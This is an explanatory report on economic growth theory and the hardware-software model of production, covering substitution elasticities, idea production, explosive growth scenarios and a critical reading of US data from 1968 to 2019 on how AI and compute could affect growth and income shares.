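# AI as a Software Input to Production, and Whether It Can Sustain Accelerating Growth Beyond Hardware Limits

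## The growth theory needed to follow the debate

Economic growth is the increase in the goods and services that an economy produces. In the United States, output per person has grown by around 2% a year for 150 years (Jones, 2021, *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*), a pace at which incomes double about every 35 years. Economists disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will change that pace. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones thinks it quite possible that automating intelligence will speed up growth, but he expects the tasks that machines still do badly to delay most of the gain. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimate about even odds that widespread automation, followed by growth of more than 30% a year, will arrive before the century ends. Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka, in *Hardware and software*, divide the inputs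 to production in an unusual way, into the "brawn" that acts physically and the "brains" that direct it. The arguments on all sides rely on a few ideas about growth, most of which economists worked out between the 1950s and the 1990s.

### Production functions and substitution

A production function gives the output an economy can obtain from any given quantities of inputs. The simplest form is Y = F(K, L), where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers) and L is labor. Economists usually assume constant returns to scale, which means that doubling every input doubles output. They reason that production can be replicated, so a baker who builds a second bakery with the same ovens and number of staff should get twice the bread. Robert Solow, in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, the 1956 article from which most later growth models descend, pointed out that this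 assumes there is no scarce resource that nobody can add to, such as land. If the first bakery already has the only good site in town, the second one will do worse.

Constant returns apply when all the inputs increase in the same proportion. How much it helps to add ovens without adding bakers depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines and firms keep their output the same, σ is the percentage by which the ratio of machines to workers rises. Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above one and complements when it is below one.

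Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, gives trucks and trains as an example of close substitutes, and computers and communications networks as an example of complements. A country that buys many more trucks can move much more freight without laying more track, but a thousand new computers on an overloaded network spend most of their time waiting for data.

A common formula that covers both cases is Y = [½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)). As σ approaches 1, it becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = K^½ × L^½. In the table, labor stays at one unit while capital is multiplied.

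| Capital (labor = 1) | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 32 | 266 |

When σ is 0.5, adding machinery can never raise output above 2, because labor becomes the scarce input. When σ is 2, output keeps rising almost in proportion to capital. In competitive markets, when σ is below 1, the scarce input's share of income grows as the other input accumulates. At σ = 1, the shares stay constant.

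In a 2026 essay, Jones notes that people now have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s, but nobody has become 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix in an instant, but someone still has to decide which matrix is worth inverting.

### Capital alone

Solow asked what happens when an economy saves a constant fraction s of its output, turns all of it into new capital, and has a workforce that grows at a constant rate n. Write k for capital per worker and f(k) for output per worker. Then

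dk/dt = s·f(k) − n·k

The first term is the new capital per worker that saving provides. The second is the capital needed to equip new workers and keep k from falling. In the Cobb-Douglas case f(k) = k^α, and α is about one third if capital earns about a third of income. Doubling capital per worker then raises output per worker, and therefore saving, by only 26%, but it doubles the capital needed to equip new workers. As k rises, that requirement eventually equals saving. At that point k stops rising, total output grows only as fast as the workforce, and output per worker stays flat.

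If α is one third, a country that doubles its saving rate ends up with 41% higher output per worker. Its growth is faster while the economy climbs to the new level, then returns to its old rate. Economists call this a level effect, and much of the disagreement over AI is about whether automation would produce a level effect or a more lasting rise in growth.

Solow got lasting growth in output per worker by multiplying the production function by a factor A, which rises over time as technology improves. Each improvement raises output, higher output means more saving, and the additional capital raises output further. The model does not explain why A rises.

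He also worked through an exception that has since become more interesting. Take Y = (a√K + √L)², which has an elasticity of substitution of 2. As machines multiply, labor's contribution becomes negligible and output approaches a²K, so an additional machine always adds at least a² to output. If s·a² is larger than n, capital accumulation alone keeps output per worker rising without limit. With a saving rate of 20% and a² of 0.25, output growth settles toward 5% a year without technological progress. Diminishing returns therefore stop capital-led growth only when machines are poor enough substitutes for whatever the economy cannot accumulate.

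### Ideas as instructions

Romer's 1990 model explained improvements in technology within the theory itself. He described technology as instructions for combining raw materials. For example, he observed that a century earlier, the only visual use of iron oxide was as a pigment. By his own day, manufacturers had new instructions for using the same material, and they were coating plastic tape with it to record video.

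The rest of the model depends on one difference between instructions and ovens. An oven is rival, because one baker's use of it prevents another's, while a design is non-rival, because any number of factories can follow it at once. Romer's example is a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, then builds a factory with 100 workers that makes 100,000 drives a year. The firm can double production by building a second factory and hiring another 100 workers, without paying the engineers again. If it had also doubled the engineering time to 20,000 hours, it might have designed a 30-megabyte drive for the same production line, and the two factories would have produced three times the original storage capacity. Doubling all the inputs, including design, would then have more than doubled output, which is increasing returns to scale. This follows from non-rivalry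 and the ordinary replication argument that a second identical factory doubles output.

It also causes a problem for competitive markets, because a firm that sold each drive at the cost of making one more would never recover the cost of the 10,000 design hours. In Romer's model, a patent therefore gives the designer a monopoly over the product. Other inventors may still study the patent and learn from it.

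Romer modeled the growth of ideas as dA/dt = δ·H·A, where A is the stock of designs, H is the skilled labor in research and δ is a constant. Economists call this kind of equation an idea production function. Dividing both sides by A shows that ideas grow at the rate δ·H, so a constant research staff yields a constant growth rate forever, and doubling the staff doubles that rate. The result comes entirely from making dA/dt exactly proportional to A, and Romer acknowledged that unbounded growth is "more like an assumption than a result of the model".

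### When ideas become harder to find

The trouble with the equation is that it fits the record badly. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the link from more research to faster growth is inconsistent with the history of the industrialized countries, and he proposed a modified model that has become the usual starting point for work on AI. In the notation of his 2021 survey,

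growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

where R is the number of researchers. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort, and a positive β means that each proportional improvement is harder to find than the one before. For growth to hold steady, R^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, that happens when ideas grow at λn/β. Lasting growth therefore requires a research workforce that keeps growing, and in the long run the size of the population limits the workforce.

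In the simplest case, where λ = β = 1, a constant number of researchers adds the same number of new ideas each year to an ever larger stock. If A starts out growing at 2% a year, its first doubling takes 50 years, the second 100 and the third 200. A never stops growing, but its growth rate falls toward zero.

The best-known evidence comes from computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2010, but Jones's survey, drawing on his work with Nicholas Bloom, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, reports that each doubling took 18 times as much research effort at the end of that period as in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, productivity growth has been flat or falling while research effort has risen severalfold. Americans did not notice as large a slowdown in living standards as the equation might suggest, which Jones explains by other factors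 that were also rising. He attributes only about 20% of US growth since 1950 to population growth, and more than 80% to longer schooling, better use of talent and other resources, and a larger share of people in research. None of these can keep rising indefinitely, so he thinks growth could slow markedly. He lists AI among the forces that could push the other way, because if machines can replace people in finding ideas, the number of researchers no longer depends on the number of people.

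### The AK case

Suppose that output is proportional to capital: Y = A × K, with A constant. Every new machine then adds as much output as the last. If the economy saves a fraction s of its output, capital and output both grow at the rate s × A. With A at 0.3 and a saving rate of 20%, growth is 6% a year. Doubling the saving rate raises growth to 12% permanently, whereas in Solow's standard case the same change gave a one-time gain of 41%. In *Perspectives on Growth Theory* (1994), Solow remarked that the newer growth theory of the 1980s began with special ways of assuming constant returns to capital.

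The assumption that all inputs can be accumulated long looked artificial, because an economy cannot manufacture workers. AI is the reason to reconsider it. Erdil and Besiroglu start from a production function with constant returns to capital and labor together, and let investment buy digital workers as well as machines. Saving can then double both inputs, which doubles output and the next round of investment. Diminishing returns never set in, because both inputs grow together. The argument depends on digital workers that can replace people throughout the economy. It also assumes that scarce land does not limit production, an assumption Solow pointed out in 1956.

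An AK economy grows at a constant rate, but if A rises along with output, the growth rate rises too. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) gives an example, assuming for simplicity that all tasks are alike. In its model, accumulated data raise productivity, and A equals output raised to some power ω. If ω = ½, Y = A × K becomes Y = K². Capital then grows at the rate s × K, which doubles each time capital doubles, and output becomes infinite at a definite date. In Erdil and Besiroglu's version, new ideas, rather than data, raise A. Growth accelerates without limit if the combined returns to capital and ideas exceed one, which can happen even while ideas are becoming harder to find.

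### Constant, accelerated and explosive growth

Doubling times make these outcomes easier to compare. An economy growing at 3% a year doubles its output every 23 years, and one growing at 20% does so in just under four. The table follows three economies that each take 23 years to double their output the first time. The first stays at 3%. The second then jumps to 20% and stays there, which is a growth acceleration. In the third, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, which is explosive growth.

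| Output, as a multiple of its starting level | Constant 3% | 3%, then 20% | Each doubling twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | year 23 | year 23 | year 23 |
| 4 | year 47 | year 27 | year 35 |
| 16 | year 94 | year 35 | year 44 |
| 256 | year 188 | year 50 | year 47 |
| 1,024 | year 234 | year 58 | year 47 |

The explosive economy is well behind the accelerated one for decades, and an observer in year 30 could easily mistake it for a modest version of the accelerated one. It grows about 6% a year during its second doubling, which many countries have managed while catching up with richer ones. During the fifth doubling it grows about 60% a year, and before the end of year 47 its output becomes infinite. Since that is impossible, some limit outside the equations must slow growth first, and a forecast of explosive growth is only as good as its account of where that limit lies.

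Authors also use the word "explosive" differently. Erdil and Besiroglu call growth explosive when world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30% in a year. Steady growth of 35% a year would count, even though the rate never rises, but the first forty years of the third economy would not.

The three paths differ in whether some necessary input fails to grow with the rest. For most of history, human thought has been one such input. Romer contrasted a design with a person's ability to add, which lives in one body, costs as much to teach to the second pupil as to the first, and is lost when that person dies. A program that can do the same cognitive work escapes these limits because it can be copied for almost nothing, but each running copy still occupies a chip and draws power. Growiec (2020), in *What Will Drive Long-Run Growth in the Digital Age?*, concludes that research will remain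 the main engine of growth unless machines eventually perform every essential task in production or research, in which case the accumulation of programmable hardware will replace it. Much of the dispute about AI and growth is over which input becomes scarce once cognitive work can be copied.

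## How the hardware-software model of production works

Capital and labor are awkward categories for working out which input will become scarce. A lathe that cuts metal and a laptop that computes where to cut both count as capital, and a bricklayer's wage pays for both lifting and judgment. In his 2019 working paper *The Hardware-Software Model*, Jakub Growiec, an economist at SGH Warsaw School of Economics, proposes sorting inputs by what they contribute. Hardware covers physical labor, traditional machines and programmable devices, while software covers human cognitive work, pre-programmed code and AI.

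He developed the idea in a 2022 book, *Accelerating Economic Growth*, and then worked with Julia Jabłońska and Aleksandra Parteka to measure the two inputs for the United States. Their first joint version, *Hardware and Software over the Course of Long-Run Growth*, came out in 2023. The Brookings Institution published the fullest statement, *Hardware and software*, in August 2024. Along the way, "programmable hardware" became "compute", and AI moved from its own category into "digital software", alongside spreadsheets and operating systems.

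### Action and instructions

The model takes its premise from physics. Making anything requires a physical action, which uses energy, and information in the form of instructions that start and direct the action. A laser cutter and a cutting pattern, for example, make nothing unless they are used together. Even products that seem to have no physical side need both, since a translation reaches its reader only after chips switch currents and a screen lights up. Output is Y = F(X, S), where hardware X performs the action and software S provides the instructions. Because both are necessary, F(0, S) = F(X, 0) = 0.

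Growiec and his co-authors also assume that hardware and software are complements, with an elasticity of substitution σ below one. If there were only one way to make a product, σ would be zero. Some flexibility is likely, because producers can often make up for worse instructions by using more resources. For example, a delivery firm with poor route planning can still deliver every parcel if it runs more vans.

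*Hardware and software* presents this complementarity as a consequence of physics, but the premise supports only the claim that both inputs are essential. The Cobb-Douglas function, where σ is 1, also gives zero output when either input is missing, yet it lets better software raise output without limit while hardware stays fixed. A σ below 1 is therefore an additional claim about the economy, and most of the model's predictions depend on it.

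People and machines can each supply both action and instructions, which gives four inputs:

| | From people | From machines |
|---|---|---|
| Physical action (hardware, X) | Physical labor, L | Physical capital, K, including compute |
| Instructions (software, S) | Cognitive work, H | Digital software, Ψ, including AI |

Within each row the two inputs are substitutes. If a person and a machine make the same movements, or follow the same instructions, the result should be the same.

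Growiec calls the replacement of people by machines mechanization in the top row and automation in the bottom row. The power loom mechanized the weaver's arm movements. The Jacquard loom of 1804 was an early case of automation because it read its pattern from punched cards instead of taking instructions from a person at the controls. Mechanization spread widely from about 1800. Apart from early cases like the Jacquard loom, automation began around 1980.

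Growiec (2022), in *Mechanization, Automation and the Labor Market*, argues that mechanization and automation have very different consequences for work. During the Industrial Revolution, machines took over physical labor and firms hired more people to supply instructions. That history, which optimists often cite to show that new jobs replace old ones, covers only the case where machines replace muscle and people can move into cognitive work. If machines replace cognitive work as well, people have no third kind of work to move into. *Hardware and software* concludes that machines have mostly replaced people in physical labor, as they did horses, but have not yet done so in cognitive work.

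In the model, AI belongs to the same revolution as computers. Growiec (2023), in *Industry 4.0?*, places steam and electricity in one revolution, which expanded physical action, and computers and AI in another, which expanded information processing. In this scheme, AI is to the computer what electricity was to the steam engine. AI speeds up automation, especially of non-routine work, but performs the same function as earlier programs. By contrast, the economist Robert Gordon treats computers as the third wave of the Industrial Revolution, and Klaus Schwab adds AI as a fourth.

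### The equation, term by term

The central equation of the model is

Y = F(ζN + K, A(hN + ψχK))

The first argument is hardware and the second is software.

| Symbol | Meaning | Can it grow without limit? |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of workers | Only with population |
| ζ | Physical work per worker, in machine equivalents | No |
| K | Physical capital, including computers | Yes, through investment |
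| χ | Share of compute in physical capital | No, at most 1 |
| A | Technological knowledge, the stock of useful instructions | Yes |
| h | Skill per worker | No |
| ψ | Algorithmic skill, or how well programs perform the tasks that A describes | No |

Physical labor is L = ζN. If each worker can move a tenth as much earth per day as a small digger, ten workers add the equivalent of one small digger to the economy's hardware. Human cognitive work is H = AhN, where A is knowledge, h is skill per person and N is the number of people. Education can raise h only up to a point, because schooling has diminishing returns, people die, and they cannot rewire their brains to think more efficiently. Digital software is Ψ = AψχK. Its skill term, ψ, also has a ceiling, at error-free performance or possibly well below it.

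N appears twice because each worker does both physical and mental work. K appears twice because computers are physical machines that also run programs. Knowledge multiplies both kinds of software, human thinking and computer programs, because both can use the same ideas. For example, a surgeon can learn a new technique by reading about it, and a surgical robot can use the same technique once someone has programmed it.

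As in Romer's model, knowledge is non-rival, so doubling X and the bracketed term hN + ψχK doubles output, and doubling A as well more than doubles it.

### Why digital software grows with compute

Programs cost almost nothing to copy, so a firm can double its digital software just by doubling the number of servers that run it, whereas doubling human cognitive work requires finding and training twice as many people. The model therefore makes Ψ proportional to χK.

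Two versions of a small economy show how much this changes. Both have 100 workers, with ζ, h and A all equal to 1 and σ equal to 0.5 with equal weights, so that Y = 2XS/(X + S). In the first, no capital is compute. In the second, a tenth of it is (χ = 0.1) and ψ is 0.5, so each unit of capital supplies 0.05 units of software.

| Capital, K | Output without compute | Output with compute | Digital share of software |
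|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 133 | 138 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 183 | 264 | 33% |
| 10,000 | 198 | 1,133 | 83% |
| 100,000 | 200 | 9,706 | 98% |

At first the two economies look almost the same. Without compute, output can never exceed 200, because 100 people can direct only a limited amount of machinery. With compute, investment adds both instructions and physical action, so output eventually rises almost in proportion to capital. This is the AK case, and it arises without any change in technology, skill or the number of workers.

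The result depends on several assumptions. The model leaves out patents, licenses and secrecy, although many firms keep their best programs to themselves. It also assumes that no physical obstacle prevents software from performing every cognitive task that people can. Growiec and his co-authors point out that the result doesn't require programs to surpass people, as long as there is enough compute to run them.

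When Growiec summarized the model for the forum LessWrong, in *The Hardware-Software Framework*, a reader objected to his description of software as "disembodied". The reader wrote that every program exists in some physical form, and that what matters is that a different physical form could do the same work. The equation already accounts for software's need for a physical form, because digital software is zero when there is no compute to run it on.

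### Familiar models as special cases

Setting terms to zero recovers several models that economists already use. If machines do all the physical work (ζ = 0) and people do all the thinking (χ = 0), the equation becomes Y = F(K, AhN), the standard model of capital and labor in which technology makes labor more productive. Growth economists usually assume that technology has this effect. Here it follows from treating knowledge as software, since human thought is the only software in such an economy.

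If people still do some physical work, the equation is Y = F(ζN + K, AhN). An excavator then replaces the people who dig and makes the engineer who plans the excavation more valuable. Economists call this capital-skill complementarity, and many have used it to explain why skilled workers' wages have risen relative to unskilled workers'.

Each of the two revolutions begins when a negligible term starts to grow. Before the Industrial Revolution there were hardly any machines with their own source of energy, so K was close to a small constant that stood for land. Output was then roughly N × F(ζ, Ah). As knowledge improves without limit, output per worker approaches a ceiling of ζ × a_X, where a_X = F(1, ∞) is the most that a unit of hardware can produce with perfect instructions. In the numerical example, a_X is 2. Better farming methods could bring a pre-industrial economy closer to the ceiling,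 but only machines could raise the ceiling. Steam engines and their successors let K grow, and computers later let χ rise above zero.

This account of farming is rough. Watermills, sailing ships and draft animals supplied outside energy long before 1800. Adding land to physical labor also treats them as perfect substitutes, which implies that a farmer could make up for a lost field by working harder. In most models of pre-industrial economies, land and labor are complements, so population growth makes people poorer. The hardware-software equation fits the industrial and digital periods better.

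The model also does not explain why a revolution happens. Growiec and his co-authors suggest that a shortage of one input may raise the demand for inventions that relieve it, but in the equation K and χ start to rise for reasons outside the model. The model does predict which input will be scarce after a revolution.

### Income goes to the scarce input

Suppose firms pay each input what an additional unit of it adds to output. With α as the weight on hardware and θ = (σ − 1)/σ, the production function is

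Y = [αX^θ + (1 − α)S^θ]^(1/θ)

An extra unit of hardware adds α(X/Y)^(θ−1) to output. Multiplying that by X and dividing by Y gives the share of income that goes to hardware, π_X = α(X/Y)^θ. The software share follows in the same way, and the ratio of the two is

π_X / π_S = [α/(1 − α)] × (X/S)^θ

When σ is below one, θ is negative, so the input that becomes relatively more plentiful loses income share. At σ = 0.5, θ is −1, and a tenfold increase in hardware relative to software cuts the ratio of their income shares to a tenth, because the relative price of hardware falls proportionally more than its relative quantity rises. If σ were above one, the input that became more plentiful would gain share.

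Within hardware and within software, by contrast, people and machines split the income in proportion to the work each supplies. This is because a unit of work earns the same whether a person or a machine does it. Physical labor's share of hardware income is ζN/(ζN + K), which shrinks as machines accumulate. People therefore gain when software as a whole is scarce but lose when machines supply most of it.

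In the numerical example without compute, labor's share of income rises from 83% to almost 100% as capital grows from 100 to 100,000, because human thought becomes increasingly scarce. With compute, labor's share falls from 80% to 2% over the same range. Software's share of income is still about 95% at the end, but nearly all of it goes to the owners of the programs and of the machines that run them.

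Growiec (2025), in *Hardware, Software, and the Future of Economic Growth*, a set of lecture slides, traces the scarce input through five steps:

| Period | Production function | Scarce input |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-industrial | N × F(ζ, Ah) | Physical labor (and land) |
| Industrial, early | F(ζN + K, AhN) | Machines |
| Industrial, late | F(K, AhN) | Human cognitive work |
| Digital, early | F(ζN + K, A(hN + ψχK)) | Digital software |
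| Digital, late | K × F(1, Aψχ) | Compute |

The early industrial step matches the rising capital share of the early nineteenth century, which influenced Marx. From the late nineteenth century, machines were plentiful enough that firms competed for people who could direct them, and wages and the returns to education rose. If knowledge then grows as fast as machines per worker, the income shares become constant, as they were for much of the twentieth century.

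*Hardware and software* predicts that in the digital period the share of income going to human cognitive work falls and the share going to digital software rises. The paper suggests that accountants often record income from software and data as profit, which would help explain why measured profits and markups have risen since the 1980s. Greater market power would also raise both, so the trend is weak evidence for the model.

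The last step requires knowledge to keep improving. In the example with compute and 100,000 units of capital, hardware earns 5% of income. If knowledge (A) rises a hundredfold, software becomes plentiful and hardware's share rises to 84%. Output rises only seventeenfold, because a unit of hardware can never yield more than 2 units of output. Human work contributes almost nothing at this stage, and the model predicts that most income would go to whoever owns the compute.

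### The missing energy, materials and data

The model's premise starts from energy, but its equation has no term for it. *Hardware and software* treats energy, raw materials and data as free and unlimited, or at least cheap enough never to limit production, and gives solar power as an example. It leaves the case in which these inputs do limit production for later research.

The omission matters most in the late digital stage, which assumes that machines can multiply forever, even though each one needs power and metal. If energy is also essential and a poor substitute for the other two inputs, a fixed supply of it caps output just as fixed hardware does. The physical limits on power and chips then determine how long this stage can continue.

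The hardware-software model has a similar problem with data, because its knowledge variable, A, counts only ideas. Growiec and his co-authors follow the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in distinguishing ideas, or instructions for making something, from other information, such as driving records, that can help to produce ideas. In *Data-Driven Automation*, by contrast, accumulated data raise productivity, and that feedback can make growth explosive. The hardware-software model cannot produce this effect or show progress slowing for lack of data.

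### One aggregate for many tasks

Suppose a lawyer at a law firm takes 50 minutes to draft a contract and ten to check it. If software drafts instantly but only a lawyer can check, the lawyer goes from one contract an hour to six, and adding compute can't raise that number. Software and the lawyer are perfect substitutes in drafting but complements in producing the whole contract. If software can also check, the number of contracts depends only on compute.

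The term hN + ψχK in the main equation describes the firm once software can do the checking. Its two parts are added because the baseline model excludes essential cognitive tasks that only people can do. Most economists who model automation task by task start by assuming the opposite, that machines can do only some tasks. The baseline model therefore assumes an answer to one of the main questions about AI and growth, which is whether any essential cognitive tasks will remain that only people can do.

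*Industry 4.0?* uses a more general form that leaves the question open:

Y = F(G₁(ζN, K), G₂(AhN, AψχK))

G₁ combines the two kinds of hardware and G₂ the two kinds of software. The elasticity of substitution in G₂ is above one under full automation and below one under partial automation, when human cognitive work stays scarce however much compute the economy has. Growiec and his co-authors choose a value well below one for the US data, which cover a time when software could do far fewer tasks. The elasticity summarizes in one number which tasks machines can and cannot do, so a value measured from past data may be a poor guide to an economy in which those tasks have changed.

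The hardware side also makes a strong, less discussed assumption. The term ζN + K implies that machines can take over all physical work, including nursing and repairing old plumbing. It also counts compute as ordinary physical capital, so graphics chips add as much to X as the same quantity of excavators. Compute is defined to include robots, which can do physical work. But if chips and robot arms are complements, an economy that invests mainly in chips will run short of robot arms, and the equation does not capture this shortage.

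### Why a faster chip counts as more hardware

In the model, new knowledge improves only software. Growiec and his co-authors reason that physical work varies in quantity but not in quality. A truck that carries a heavier load on the same fuel or a chip that performs more calculations on the same current therefore counts as additional K. A more precise tool or a better-organized production line counts as better software because it directs the same physical work more effectively.

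They also draw the line there because unlimited gains in the work hardware does per unit of energy would break the laws of thermodynamics, while they see no comparable limit on the number of useful ideas. If hardware could also improve forever, it would never become scarce, and growth under full automation would become explosive. Classing all progress as software-augmenting rules this out by assumption.

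In *Industry 4.0?*, K grows according to dK/dt = sY − δK, where s is the saving rate and δ the rate at which capital wears out. A unit of saved output therefore always buys one unit of capital. But if K measures how much work machines can do, better chip designs mean that the same spending buys more K each year. *Hardware and software* itself cites estimates that the energy needed for a given amount of computation has halved every year and a half for 60 years, and that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2014. The equation for K omits these gains. They must end eventually, so the simplification is reasonable for the very long run, but it could be badly wrong for the next few decades.

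The model does allow for one kind of improvement in hardware. A new type of programmable machine, perhaps a quantum computer or one that uses a new energy source, would enter the equation as X = ζN + K + ωM. Here M is the quantity of new machines, each of which does ω times as much as a unit of K, and ω is much larger than one. This is equivalent to hardware-augmenting progress that arrives in a single jump.

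### Research, and two symbols with changing meanings

Research in the model also needs both action and instructions. A drug trial takes hospitals and laboratory equipment as well as scientists. The idea production function is

dA/dt = Φ(ζN + K, A^φ(hN + ψχK))

The exponent φ sets how much existing knowledge helps research. At φ = 1, existing knowledge raises the effectiveness of instructions as much in research as in production. It helps research more than production when φ is above 1, and less when φ is below 1. When φ is negative, past discoveries make research harder, because researchers have already found the easier ideas. *Industry 4.0?* also subtracts a term for knowledge that people lose or that goes out of date, as happened after the fall of Rome.

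In some of his other work, Growiec multiplies the whole equation by A^φ, as Jones does. With constant returns to scale, A^φ × Φ(X, S) equals Φ(A^φX, A^φS), so new ideas make both laboratory equipment and scientists more productive without limit. Growiec moved A^φ inside the software term in 2023 to avoid this, but his 2025 slides use the older form again. Because the two forms place A^φ differently, the same research process can have φ = 1 in one work and φ = 0 in another.

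The symbol α changes meaning too:

| Work | φ | α |
|---|---|---|
| *Industry 4.0?* | Exponent on knowledge inside software | Hardware that each unit of capital supplies once machines do nearly all physical work |
| *Hardware and software* | Exponent on knowledge inside software | Weight on hardware in the production function |
| Growiec (2025 slides) | Exponent on knowledge multiplying the whole equation | Both of the above |

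From here on, φ is the exponent inside the software term, and α is the weight on hardware and is unrelated to the exponent in Solow's function. α_K is the amount of hardware that each unit of capital eventually supplies, and it equals one when people and machines are perfect substitutes in physical work. a_X is the maximum output per unit of hardware, although *Industry 4.0?* and the slides call it a_K. Uppercase Ψ is always the quantity of digital software, and lowercase ψ is its skill.

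## What US data show about hardware and software, 1968 to 2019

No statistical agency publishes figures for hardware and software in this wide sense, so Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka built series for all four inputs in *Hardware and software*, using US data for 1968 to 2019. They call this a first attempt, and nobody else appears to have tried.

### Sorting hours of work

The researchers started from O*NET, a US database that describes the tasks, skills and tools of almost 1,000 occupations. They used seven of its scales as indicators of manual work, including operating vehicles, making repetitive motions, handling tools and needing manual dexterity. They converted each scale to a score from 0 to 100, averaged the scores for each occupation, and treated the average as the manual share of the job and the rest as cognitive. A job with an average score of 40 supplies 16 manual and 24 cognitive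 hours in a 40-hour week.

The scores measure how important an activity is, not how long it takes. For example, dexterity is vital even to a surgeon who spends most of the week on consultations and notes. The level of the manual share is therefore rather arbitrary, and its trend is more informative.

To get the trend, the researchers combined the shares with hours worked by occupation from the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of US households. Cognitive work rose from about 58% of labor in 1968 to 64% in 2019. The whole increase comes from people moving between occupations, because the task scores come from a single edition of O*NET. A secretary who typed letters in 1968 has the same scores as one who managed databases in 2019. Growiec and his co-authors call the result conservative for this reason.

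They also estimate that an hour of cognitive work pays only about 10% more than an hour of manual work. The method makes a small gap likely because it assigns the same hourly wage to both kinds of work within an occupation, so the gap reflects only differences between occupations.

### Sorting capital

For capital, the researchers used investment data from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the national accounts. They counted buildings and other structures entirely as hardware, and intellectual property products, which include research and films as well as computer programs, entirely as digital software. They divided the remaining 25 categories, all equipment, between the two according to the jobs that use each tool. The more manual the jobs, the more of the equipment they counted as hardware.

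This rule departs from the theory, in which a computer is always hardware. In the data, a computer used mainly by accountants counts mostly as digital software. Photocopiers and office furniture also count partly as digital software, because office workers use them.

The researchers then calculated capital stocks by adding each year's investment and subtracting depreciation. Structures lose 2.6% of their value a year and computers 31.5%. After five years, a warehouse still counts for 88% of its original value in the stock, compared with 15% for a computer.

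By this method, digital software made up about 48% of US capital in 2019, up only five points from 43% in 1968. The 1968 figure is hard to believe, since Growiec dates the digital revolution to about 1980. Intellectual property products cannot account for it either. They rose from 8% of US investment in 1947 to 26% in 2013, according to a study of the US labor share cited by the World Economic Forum (2016). Much of the 1968 "digital software" must have been ordinary equipment used by people in cognitive jobs.

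Growiec and his co-authors tested the rule by using only the tools of the 100, 200 or 300 most manual and most cognitive jobs. This lowered the estimated stock of digital software, most of all with 100 jobs, but hardly changed its growth with 200 or 300. The choice of jobs therefore affects the trend less than the level, although every version relies on the same link between tools and manual work.

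### Growth rates and contributions

No data series measures the stock of knowledge, A, so the researchers assumed it grew by 1.5% a year. The growth rates below for cognitive work and digital software include that assumption. Each input's contribution is its growth rate multiplied by its share of income. Cognitive work, for example, earned about 40% of income on average and grew by 2.8% a year, so it contributed about 1.1 percentage points.

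| Input | Average growth a year | Contribution to GDP growth of 2.71% | Share of GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cognitive work | 2.8% | 1.13 points | 41.7% |
| Digital software | 4.8% | 0.75 points | 27.9% |
| Physical capital | 2.8% | 0.64 points | 23.7% |
| Physical labor | 0.8% | 0.17 points | 6.1% |
| Unexplained | | 0.02 points | 0.8% |

Overall, software grew by 3.5% a year and hardware by 1.8%. Over the whole period, the share of machines rose by about 60% in hardware and 88% in software. Automation sped up after the early 2000s.

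The unexplained part is tiny by design, because the researchers chose the 1.5% rate of progress so that the model would roughly match GDP growth. Ordinary growth accounting leaves a large remainder, which economists attribute to technology. When the assumed progress is separated out using average income shares, it accounts for about 0.84 percentage points, or 31% of growth, more than any single input. Physical capital comes next with 24%, ahead of cognitive hours and the stock of digital software, which contribute about 19% each. *Hardware and software* gives the leading role to those last two inputs.

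Without the assumed progress, the stock of digital software grew by about 3.3% a year, only half a percentage point faster than physical capital. Yet the same paper cites an estimate that the world's general-purpose computing capacity has grown by 58% a year since the 1980s. If digital software scales with compute, as in the theory, it should have grown many times faster than this series. The series measures firms' spending, adjusted for prices and depreciation, and spending is a poor guide to how much instruction the machines supplied.

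The official US growth accounts, the *Integrated BEA-BLS Industry-Level Production Account* (BEA, 2026), attribute 0.20 percentage points of the 2.33% average growth between 1997 and 2024 to software capital, or about 9% of the total. Research and development contributed 0.13 points, entertainment originals 0.02, and computers and communications equipment 0.22. Together the four contributed 0.57 points, close to the 0.51 points that remain for digital software once the assumed progress is removed. The agreement is loose because the periods differ, but it suggests that the digital software series tracks information technology and intellectual property together, and that the 27.9% should not be read as the contribution of computer programs alone.

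The accounts do support the claim that physical labor plays a small role. From 1997 to 2024, workers with a college degree accounted for all the growth in US labor input, and the contribution of workers without one was slightly negative.

### Elasticities chosen to fit averages

To find the income shares, the researchers put numbers into the general form of the model, in which each pair of inputs has its own elasticity of substitution and its own weights:

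| Inputs combined | Elasticity of substitution | Weight on the first input |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and software | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Physical labor and physical capital | Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 0.45 |
| Human cognitive work and digital software | 0.36 | 0.71 |

Growiec and his co-authors chose these elasticities rather than estimating them statistically. They set them, along with the weights and the rate of progress, so that the model roughly matched three averages: GDP growth of 2.7%, a labor share of income of 61%, and the 10% premium for cognitive work. The chosen values give a labor share of 60% and a premium of 17%. The researchers also ruled out values that made the labor share or the premium vary implausibly over time.

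The three averages provide very little information about the elasticities. At the midpoint of the sample, labor's share is 0.44 × 0.45 + 0.56 × 0.71 = 0.60, whatever the elasticities are. The premium at that point also depends only on the weights and quantities. Average growth barely changes with the elasticities. With the same weights and every elasticity set to one, the function still gives growth of about 2.7% a year.

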